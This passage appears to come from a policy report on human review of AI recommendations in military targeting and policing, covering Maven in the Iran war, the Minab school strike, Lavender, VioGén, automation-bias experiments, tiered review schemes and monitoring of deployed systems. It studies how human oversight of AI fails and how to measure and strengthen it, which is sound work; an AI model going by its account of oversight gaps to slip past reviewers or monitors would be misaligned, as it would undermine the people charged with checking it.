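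At 12 minutes per target, the first day needed 34 reviewers, more than twice the 16 needed on an average day in the first 13. Planners can spread the work by checking fixed sites before a war starts. But the command counted only targets struck, so any proposals that reviewers rejected would add to their work.

It is unknown how many of the 1,000 came from AI. The command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds" and that humans would always make the final decisions. He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during* (2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says Maven, combined with Anthropic's Claude, can list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran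 war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said the combination suggested "hundreds of targets" with coordinates. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says AI helped achieve the pace but gives no evidence of how much it contributed. Central Command has not published how long its staff spent on each target or what share they rejected.

The most detailed account of the checks concerns the strike on the girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation said that the site went into Maven with an old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing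 target lists in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took several minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the strike. It adds that it is unclear whether anyone asked to have new satellite photos compared with old ones, which could have shown the site's new walls and separate entrance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform issued alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

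These accounts broadly agree that the error was in the data before the software ranked anything, and that people in a hurry skipped the steps that might have exposed it. But the accounts come from unnamed officials who may want to protect themselves or their programmes. According to Air Force Times, officials had still not explained whether a human verified the target. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that, in October, advisers to the defense secretary planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the November elections at the earliest.

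Staffing was part of the problem. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school. At 12 minutes per target and six hours a day, ten people could review 1,000 targets in about three and a half days, while one person would need 34 days. The Los Angeles Times also reports that planners decided not to involve the team, so a larger team might not have reviewed the school either. The newspaper's sources could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

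### What each way of choosing misses

If an agency can't spend 12 minutes on every recommendation, it can review some properly and others not at all. To compare the options, we can assume that 200 of the unit's 4,000 daily recommendations are for something irreversible, such as a strike or an armed raid. Another 800 affect somebody's rights in a way the agency can at least partly correct later, such as a border search or a watchlist entry. The remaining 3,000 are for internal steps, such as which intercept an analyst should read next. In each group, 2% are wrong.

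Assume also that the model gives each recommendation a confidence score. Assume that the lowest-scoring tenth, 400 recommendations, is spread evenly over the three groups and that 8% of it is wrong. Those 400 then contain 32 of the 80 errors, and the other 3,600 contain 48.

| What a person reviews, for 12 minutes each | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed | Errors that come before a reviewer | Errors that pass unseen |
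|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4,000 | 134 | 80 | 0 |
| Irreversible or rights-affecting actions | 1,000 | 34 | 20 | 60 |
| The least confident tenth | 400 | 14 | 32 | 48 |
| A random tenth | 400 | 14 | 8 | 72 |

Even a full review covers only what the software recommended, and it can miss errors in records that the reviewer and the software share.

Reviewing every recommended strike adds relatively little labour. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a single drone strike in Ukraine involves three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. If four people each spend half an hour on a strike, a 12-minute review adds a tenth to the labour. Fully reviewing every suggestion about which intercept to read would be much harder to justify.

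If people review only irreversible or rights-affecting actions, a person reviews every proposed strike. The 60 errors this rule misses are all in internal steps, which is acceptable only if they stay harmless. They can cause harm if, for example, an analyst never receives the right intercept and so cannot warn anyone about what it contains. The rule also depends on who decides which recommendations need review, a weakness it shares with the US category of high-impact AI.

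Agencies can also choose which recommendations to review by the wrong measure of importance. One of +972 Magazine's sources argued that only senior Hamas commanders were worth an officer's time. This ranks targets by their value to the army, but a reviewer is there to prevent harm from mistakes, and a family in the wrong house was in just as much danger whatever rank the software had assigned to the target. Two of the officers said the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

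Reviewing the least confident outputs finds the most errors per reviewer. With this rule, 14 reviewers see 32 errors, four times as many as in a random selection of the same size. But the rule misses errors in outputs to which the model gives high confidence, including two or three of the four errors a day among the 200 irreversible recommendations. If the unit relied on this rule alone, it could carry out more than 800 wrong strikes and raids a year that no one had reviewed.

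A confidence score can't prevent this because it comes from the same model and data as the recommendation. It measures how well a case fits what the model has learned. If a militant has given his phone to his brother, the calls and contacts on record may still fit perfectly, and the score will be high. If a database still labels a school as a military compound, the error won't lower the score from a model that relies on that label. An enemy who builds a decoy is trying to raise the score. Even a perfectly calibrated model, one that is right 99% of the time when its score is 99%, makes about 36 errors in 3,600 recommendations with that score.

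Evidence from outside the model is a better reason to call in a reviewer than the model's confidence. An old photograph or a conflicting record in another database should trigger a review even when the model is highly confident. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Such a function needs access to the records that contradict each other, and an agency should require anyone who dismisses its alerts to sign for the decision.

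A random 10% sample misses about nine tenths of every kind of error, so an error that occurs once a week will turn up in it about once in ten weeks. But random sampling is the only rule that takes little reviewer time and doesn't depend on somebody's idea of where the errors are, so it can reveal high-confidence mistakes and wrongly sorted recommendations. Its proper use is to estimate how many errors the other rules miss. In the officers' account of Lavender, the army used a sample to justify dropping almost all other checks, and the sample did not protect the people outside it.

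### Splitting a decision into small steps

Software can also weaken any rule that requires review only of serious decisions, by dividing a serious decision into minor ones. A busy agency may find this convenient because it leaves fewer decisions to review.

Suppose a system mistakenly merges two phone records and attributes them to one man. It then raises his risk score, puts him on a list for closer attention, assigns a drone to follow his phone, and reports that the phone has arrived at an address. None of these five outputs proposes a strike, so none reaches the threshold for review. When an officer finally asks a commander to approve a strike, the file contains five entries that agree because the last four depend on the first. A reviewer who checks only the latest entry will confirm that the phone is at the address but won't discover that it belongs to somebody else.

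Small error rates also add up across the steps of a file. If each of five steps is wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, 9.6% of files contain at least one error. An agency that reviewed only steps with an error rate above 5% would review none of these files.

The officers who described Lavender reported a similar chain. One system marked a person, and another, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked him and signalled when he had entered his home. B. said that the army "put everything into automated systems" instead of going through the people one by one, and that a man became a target as soon as he was at home. On several occasions the army bombed a house when the man was not inside, because officers had not verified the information in real time. The IDF maintains that its procedures require an individual assessment for every strike.

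An agency can close this gap by classifying each step according to the most serious action it could lead to before the next independent check. Merging the phone records would then count as part of a strike. This could move thousands of minor steps into the category that takes the most reviewer time, so the unit may prefer a single full review shortly before the strike. That works only if the reviewer returns to the raw evidence about the man's identity instead of starting from the latest entry in the file.

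### A tiered scheme for the unit

Tiers combine these rules so that the unit spends the most time where a mistake would do the most harm. The scheme below uses the same assumptions as before. Two reviewers separately check strikes and raids, while the unit reviews only a sample of the internal steps for which the model's confidence is high.

| Recommendations | Number a day | Review | Hours | Errors | Errors that pass unseen |
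|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes and raids | 200 | Two people, 15 minutes each | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Searches and watchlist entries | 800 | One person, 12 minutes | 160 | 16 | 0 |
| Internal steps, least confident tenth | 300 | One person, 12 minutes | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| Other internal steps | 2,700 | One person, 12 minutes, for a random 5% | 27 | 36 | 34 |
| Total | 4,000 | | 347 | 80 | 34 |

The scheme takes 58 reviewers a day and 97 people on the payroll, compared with 134 and 223 for a 12-minute review of every recommendation. Reviewers see about 46 of the 80 daily errors, though they will not recognise all of them. The other 34 a day go unreviewed, which adds up to more than 12,000 a year.

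How much these unseen errors matter depends on whether the steps were sorted correctly. If 1% of the 2,700 confident steps sorted as internal led to a strike without a further check, about one unseen error would reach a strike every three days. Reviewers who examine the random sample should therefore also check what each step led to.

These figures also assume that the confidence score helps predict errors. If the least confident internal steps were wrong no more often than the rest, that tier would contain 6 errors instead of 24, and the number of errors passing unseen would rise from 34 to 51. The unit can test the assumption by comparing the error rates in the two groups. If they are similar, the 60 hours would be better spent on recommendations that rest on old or conflicting evidence.

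On a day with 6,000 recommendations in the same proportions, reviewing strikes and raids takes 150 hours, and reviewing searches and watchlist entries takes 240. That is 390 hours, but the 58 reviewers have 348. The unit's head could suspend review of the least confident internal steps but keep the random sample at 135, because unfamiliar cases are most likely on a busy day. About 87 errors would then go undetected instead of 34.

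Even so, 345 searches and watchlist entries would have to wait. Reviewers should take the searches first, because a traveller is waiting at the desk, while a watchlist entry can usually wait a day. If the next day is normal and the suspension continues, they can clear all but about 40 of the waiting cases that day and finish the rest the day after.

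## Keeping reviewers from simply agreeing

Under the tiered scheme, about 46 of the unit's 80 daily errors reach a reviewer, but she prevents harm only if she recognises them. A reviewer who accepts recommendations without examining them recognises none. She may still spend 12 minutes on each case, so the problem will not show up in the staffing figures.

### Why people follow wrong recommendations

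Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a school that the software labels a barracks. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the usual starting point for this research. Students did a simulated flight task, some with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer that monitored the gauges. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who monitored the gauges themselves. Students with the computer also followed its advice when fully reliable gauges contradicted it.

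The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it, is called algorithm aversion. Armed forces have made both mistakes. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), faulty identification by Patriot missile systems and crews' habit of leaving them on automatic settings contributed to three deaths in two accidents in 2003. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew had rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Teaching reviewers to distrust software in general would therefore only replace one error with the other.

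Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. At 12 minutes per case, a reviewer in the unit sees 30 recommendations a day and gets a wrong one roughly every other day. If nobody tells her which ones were wrong, she may reasonably conclude after a few months that checking is a waste of time.

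People are also especially likely to skip independent checks under mental load, according to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a right judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while right advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate when they followed wrong advice. A hurried unit might therefore make worse mistakes without agreeing with the AI more often.

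The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A targeter who can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a form to override it will be less likely to override.

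The experimental evidence on rank and blame is less direct. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that people blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, even when the outcome is the same. To a reviewer working through a queue, accepting a recommendation can feel like inaction because the software has already proposed what to do. If she overrides a recommendation and a real launcher gets away, her superiors will notice the same day, but they may never find out if she accepts a wrong one. A junior reviewer has more reason to worry about being blamed for an override, particularly when a colonel is waiting for the target.

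### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then received a recommendation, which the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time. The likelihood of switching on an AI's advice was 20% for respondents with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a middling amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know.

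Switching is not necessarily a mistake, because the survey gave right and wrong advice at random. Respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of who follows an AI's advice than of who follows it too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When they counted only trials with wrong advice and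 adjusted for differences such as age and skill, they estimated 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey group.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging because it suggests future officers would use test results if an agency gave them any. Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit military education, though in their statistical model, background in AI did not predict errors. The cadets were also identifying aircraft for a tiny amount of course credit, with no lives at stake.

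The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public did. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it counts an unchanged answer as a rejection even if the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Many of the rejections may be cases of this kind. The total of 516 cadet trials is close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted, which suggests that rounds with initial agreement were included.

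In both aircraft experiments and the pathology experiment, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but a targeter using Maven sees the yellow box before making a judgment. The fairly low rates of automation bias in these studies may therefore apply to reviewers who already have one of the better safeguards.

Reviewers can also follow advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert, but participants in a sample of 904 were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a group. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands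 of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. It is unclear how long such alertness lasts.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether oversight prevents discrimination. In Italy and Germany, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they were using, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

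The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI equally often, but neither very closely. When the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion. The generic AI's bias still affected their choices, however. Without AI, the professionals had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this tendency, while the generic AI led them to favour men and made them less likely to choose Italians. A security agency therefore cannot assume that reviewers who often disagree with its software will correct a bias in it.

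The professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, so they had little incentive to be fair. But agencies also set incentives, and may reward the number of targets or closed cases. In interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers clearer guidance on when to override the AI and data on their own performance.

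Language models make review harder because their mistakes read well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people with experience in psychology or computer science oversee a language model that had graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, which is close to the time the officer B. said he spent on each of Lavender's targets. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out what the model was bad at and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The study involved four small groups and did not set out to measure how many errors a larger workforce would catch.

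Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, changing that level would have helped more than training the reviewers.

Only the West Point experiment involved people in military training. The others tested students, members of the public, civil servants, doctors, personnel staff and bankers, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a serving targeter or border guard would follow a wrong recommendation.

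### Detection and false alarms in the invented unit

Two rates measure a reviewer's performance. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that she rejects. Suppose the unit reviews all 4,000 recommendations each day, of which 80 are wrong and 3,920 are sound. The table compares a careful staff with a hurried one.

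| | Careful staff | Hurried staff |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 56 | 16 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 196 | 39 |
| Total overrides | 252 | 55 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 22% | 29% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 24 | 64 |

A manager who judges reviewers by how often their overrides prove right would prefer the hurried staff, even though they let through nearly three times as many errors as the careful staff. The careful staff are wrong in nearly four of every five overrides because sound recommendations are so much more common than faulty ones, not because they are bad reviewers. An override should therefore prompt a second look before the unit discards the recommendation.

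The careful staff catch 40 more errors than the hurried staff but reject 157 more sound recommendations, or about four for each additional error caught. For strikes, that is probably worth it, especially if the unit can propose a wrongly rejected target again the next day. For suggestions about which intercept to read next, the hurried staff may be good enough.

The two groups can differ in ability, meaning how well they tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, and in willingness to object. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites Langer, Baum and Schlicker, who apply the theory to people overseeing AI. In its simplest form, every recommendation produces some level of suspicion in the reviewer. The levels follow one bell curve for sound recommendations and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for wrong ones. The reviewer objects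 whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Ability is the distance between the two averages:

ability = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The careful staff score 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.17, after rounding, and the hurried staff score −0.84 + 2.33 = 1.48. The hurried staff are therefore worse at spotting errors, and they are also more reluctant to object. If they kept their poorer ability but objected as readily as the careful staff, the model predicts they would catch about 44% of errors instead of 20%. Roughly half the difference between the groups therefore comes from reluctance, which more review time alone may not fix. Real reviewers won't fit the bell curves exactly, but the calculation shows why an agency needs to measure both rates before it chooses a remedy.

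### VioGén and the 95%

Spanish police have used software called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the software calculates a level of risk. Each level comes with protective measures, from basic checks to intensive surveillance. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), police had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, and the system classed about 85% of the women as facing little risk.

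Officers are trained to overrule the VioGén score when the evidence warrants it, but they accept it about 95% of the time. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, concludes that human oversight has become a formality. She takes the figure from Eticas Foundation's *The External Audit of the VioGen System*, and The Star reports the same percentage as a finding of the New York Times. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, so the later sources may be repeating one old measurement.

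The 95% is also weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it looks. In the invented unit, careful staff accept 94% of recommendations and hurried staff 99%, so even careful review produces a high acceptance rate when most recommendations are sound. To judge the Spanish officers, one would need to know how many scores were wrong, given what the police could have found out at the time, and how many of those the officers changed.

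Sanz Gallardo reports that 55 women were murdered after VioGén had classed their risk as low or negligible. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Not all of these scores were mistakes, because a woman at low risk still faces some risk. But the numbers are high enough that an officer should not treat a low score as a reason to stop asking questions.

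Sanz Gallardo attributes the officers' behaviour to anchoring, in which people judge later information against the first value they see. She also cites workload and the apparent precision of a category such as "low risk". These explanations are plausible and consistent with the experiments, though she does not measure how much each contributes. Women may also withhold information because they are afraid or depend on the man financially, and a reviewer who sees only the completed questionnaire cannot correct for what it leaves out.

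Officers can also make things worse by overriding a system's rating. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman's risk as low and officers of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, reduced it to "not observed" without making further inquiries. In 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect her properly. An agency could let officers raise a score on suspicion but require new evidence and a second signature to lower it, because too little protection usually does more harm in this work than too much.

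Spain's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad introduced a new protocol in January 2025 through *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). According to Sanz Gallardo, the reformed system, VioGén 2, drops the "no risk" category, requires police to record context from interviews, and adds personal protection plans. The changes give officers more to go on than a score, but she offers no figures on whether officers now override the score more often or more accurately.

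### Remedies and their cost

The next table shows roughly how many reviewers each remedy would add to the 134 that the unit needs for a full review. The times are assumptions that a real agency would have to test.

| Remedy | Additional work | Extra reviewers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | 3 minutes per case | 33 |
| Written reasons | 1 minute per case | 11 |
| Second reader for everything | 12 minutes for each of 4,000 cases | 133 |
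| Second reader for strikes and raids | 12 minutes for each of 200 cases | 7 |
| Second reader for overrides | 12 minutes for each of 252 cases | 8 |
| Training on known errors | 4 days a year for each of 223 employees | 2 |
| Test cases | 12 minutes for each of 30 cases | 1 |

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the recommendation has the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people who had to decide first relied less on wrong advice. In the unit, the reviewer would open the footage without the yellow box, record what she sees, and only then learn what the software proposes. She would still know that the software had picked this footage for a reason, so her judgement would not be fully independent. Doing this for every case would take 33 extra reviewers, which the unit would find hard to staff. Doing it only for the 200 strikes and raids would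 take about two extra reviewers.

Suppliers often offer an explanation from the software instead. Green noted that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, but according to *Trusting the Tool* they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the software identifies a building as probably a barracks, a reviewer can check the date of the photograph and a link to the original intercept in seconds, while a fluent paragraph explaining the identification gives her more of the software's output.

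Written reasons take fewer resources, but the evidence for them is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent verification. A written reason could do this if it had to name a fact that did not come from the software. Without that condition, reviewers will soon paste in stock phrases such as "consistent with imagery". The unit should require reasons for acceptances as well as overrides, because requiring them only for overrides would add the kind of effort that led people in the labelling experiment to leave errors uncorrected.

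A second reader can help a great deal if she works independently. If each reader misses 30% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 9%, so 7 errors a day get through instead of 24. But if 12 of those 24 come from a false label in a database that both readers trust, the second reader catches 70% of the other 12 only, and about 16 still get through. She should therefore consult a different source and reach her own verdict before seeing her colleague's. Letting either reader block a recommendation also nearly doubles the false alarms, from 196 to 382.

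Some agencies may want to use a second AI system as the other reader because it costs less. *Trusting the Tool* examines this kind of arrangement in software security, where a language model looks for vulnerabilities using another program's findings. According to the paper's subtitle, the model deferred to those findings unevenly. A second model can therefore have its own automation bias, and the agency would have to test it like any other reviewer.

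Training should concentrate on the errors this particular system makes. Horowitz and Kahn's curve raises the possibility that a short general course on AI could increase reliance by moving people from no knowledge to a little, but it can't prove this because it compares different people at one moment. Showing reviewers 20 of the unit's own past mistakes, such as relabelled buildings and shared phones, and letting them find the fault would be more useful. Participants in both Gaudeul's and Faas's studies wanted to understand better what to look for. The unit would need to replace the examples as the software changes.

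Protecting reviewers who override recommendations takes almost no staff time, unless the unit adds a second reader for overrides. It aims to reduce the reluctance that accounts for about half the difference between the careful and hurried staff. An agency could promise not to discipline a reviewer for a wrong override if she recorded an honest reason, and stop managers from counting overrides against her in appraisals. It could also treat an override as a request for a second look instead of a final rejection, so that she doesn't bear the whole responsibility for a lost target. Experiments on blame support the idea only indirectly, and protection can't help a reviewer who lacks the evidence to be suspicious. Protection mainly strengthens the motivation to do the job, one of four conditions Faas and colleagues cite for an effective overseer, along with the power to intervene, enough knowledge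 and control over her own conduct.

### Measuring reviewers with test cases

The unit can't calculate its detection rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows which accepted recommendations were wrong. It can estimate the rate by mixing in test cases that it knows to be wrong with the real recommendations. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

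Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 test cases. Their measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 81%. This is narrow enough to rule out the hurried staff's 20%, but too wide to tell whether a change in the screen layout improved detection from 65% to 70%. The unit needs about 320 test cases to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either way.

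If each of the 223 employees receives 50 test cases a year, the unit inserts about 30 a day, and reviewing them takes the equivalent of one reviewer's working day. In a month the unit collects around 900 results, enough to estimate the overall detection rate to within three percentage points. It can also compare detection rates between the first and last hours of a shift, or between strikes and watchlist entries. Each reviewer sees only four test cases a month, so her supervisor should not use them to judge her.

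Test cases measure only how often reviewers catch flawed recommendations, so reviewers who rejected everything would score 100%. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the unit has to have independent analysts re-examine a sample of overrides. If the analysts find that 78% of a day's 252 overrides were unjustified, reviewers rejected about 196 of that day's 3,920 sound recommendations, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

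Test cases should resemble the errors the system makes. A reviewer can reject an obviously absurd target, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake, without checking the evidence. The unit should adapt past mistakes by changing the details, and include cases where the clue lies outside the software's display, such as a newer photograph in another database. Reviewers know that test cases exist but should not be able to recognise them. Somebody outside the review team has to write them, which adds to the cost.

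Some errors are hard to test for because nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. On fairness in hiring, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that if the law does not define one correct outcome, it is difficult to show that automation bias distorted an overseer's decision. A security agency can build a test case around a wrong date of birth or an outdated map, but not easily around a prediction that a man may become violent, since he may be dangerous and never attack anyone.

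The greatest practical risk is that a reviewer accepts a test case and somebody acts on it. The software must stop every test case after the review and before it reaches a commander, a border post or a watchlist. The unit should try this block with harmless cases first and make a second person responsible for it. For strikes, running the test on a separate copy of the system may be wiser, even though reviewers could then guess that they are being tested.

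When reviewers miss a test case, the unit should show them the clue they missed the same day and check whether they had the time and access to find it. If most reviewers miss the same kind of error, the unit should change what the screen shows or give them more time, and then repeat the test, since disciplining them one by one would be pointless.

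## Monitoring the system while it runs

Test cases show what share of errors the reviewers catch, but not whether the software has begun to make more errors. To detect that, the unit has to monitor the whole system. NSPM-11 requires only the ability to monitor it, so each agency has to decide what to record, what should raise an alarm and who responds.

There are few established methods for monitoring an AI system while it runs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on the subject in 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether attackers can exploit it, whether it complies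 with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. They also gave more attention to how people interact with the system than the published research does.

### What to record

The unit could keep eight entries for each recommendation, a simple version of the lineage that Darapaneni and colleagues propose.

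| Entry | What it helps an observer find out |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the error was already in the data |
| Model version | Whether errors began with an update |
| Output and confidence score | What the software proposed |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the contrary evidence was on her screen |
| Time spent and sources opened | Whether she could have checked it |
| Decision | Whether she accepted or overrode it |
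| Reason | Which fact she relied on |
| Outcome | Whether she was right |

Agencies can easily get the fourth entry wrong, because many programs rebuild old screens from current data. If a colleague corrects a photograph's date on Tuesday, anyone who reopens Monday's case will see the corrected date, and the reviewer will appear to have ignored it. The unit therefore has to save either the screen or the version of every source used to build it.

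The unit learns the outcome of a recommendation weeks later, if at all, and usually from another office. At 4,000 recommendations a day, it creates about 1.46 million records a year and can't follow them all up. It could pick 20 a day at random and spend an hour on each, which would occupy four people.

Log entries are also often stored in different places. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe had trouble keeping logs across systems with many components. A shared case number solves much of this problem if the unit introduces it before the system goes live.

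Software can use these records to calculate the number of recommendations each hour, the share that reviewers override and the typical review time, and break the figures down by model version and kind of action. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at measures in combination. Attention may be fading if reviews get shorter while the acceptance rate stays the same, if complex cases take no longer than simple ones, or if reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs is proof, since reviewers also get faster with practice.

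### Why constant human watching fails

An order to monitor a system continuously may suggest a person watching a screen. Psychologists have studied that job since the Second World War, when radar operators' performance declined during long watches. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the laboratory research to Norman Mackworth, who reported in 1948 that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, the decline in his two-hour task was most prominent after 30 minutes, and later experiments found a decline after as little as five minutes, depending on the task.

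Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause. Watchers may become less capable, less willing to object, or both. The cause affects the remedy, because rest might restore ability but do less for willingness.

If the unit limited each turn at the screen to 30 minutes, it would need 48 turns a day. If each person took six turns, with other work in between, watching one screen would take eight people a day and 14 on the payroll. Long periods of monitoring can also make work monotonous, stressful and remote from what the person trained to do, as Faas and colleagues note.

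Even people who are not tired find it harder to detect targets that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and conclude sooner that nothing is there. They raise fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer targets, so they need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm.

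*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss rare targets, and that the effect has proved hard to reduce. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that real threats make up well under 1% of cases in baggage checks. These are mostly visual searches, so the percentages may not apply to someone comparing an intercept with an address. But the unit's reviewers are also looking for something rare, since only 2% of their cases contain errors, and a person watching for faulty software updates might see two a year.

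A better system can therefore make its reviewers less alert. Suppose the supplier cuts the system's daily errors from 80 to 20, and reviewers who used to miss 30% of them now miss half. The number of missed errors falls from 24 to 10 a day, which is still a large gain, but it would have fallen to 6 if the reviewers had stayed as alert as before.

Software should therefore monitor the system continuously, because it can compare every figure with its normal range all night. When a figure leaves that range, a person should find out why.

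### A control chart for the unit

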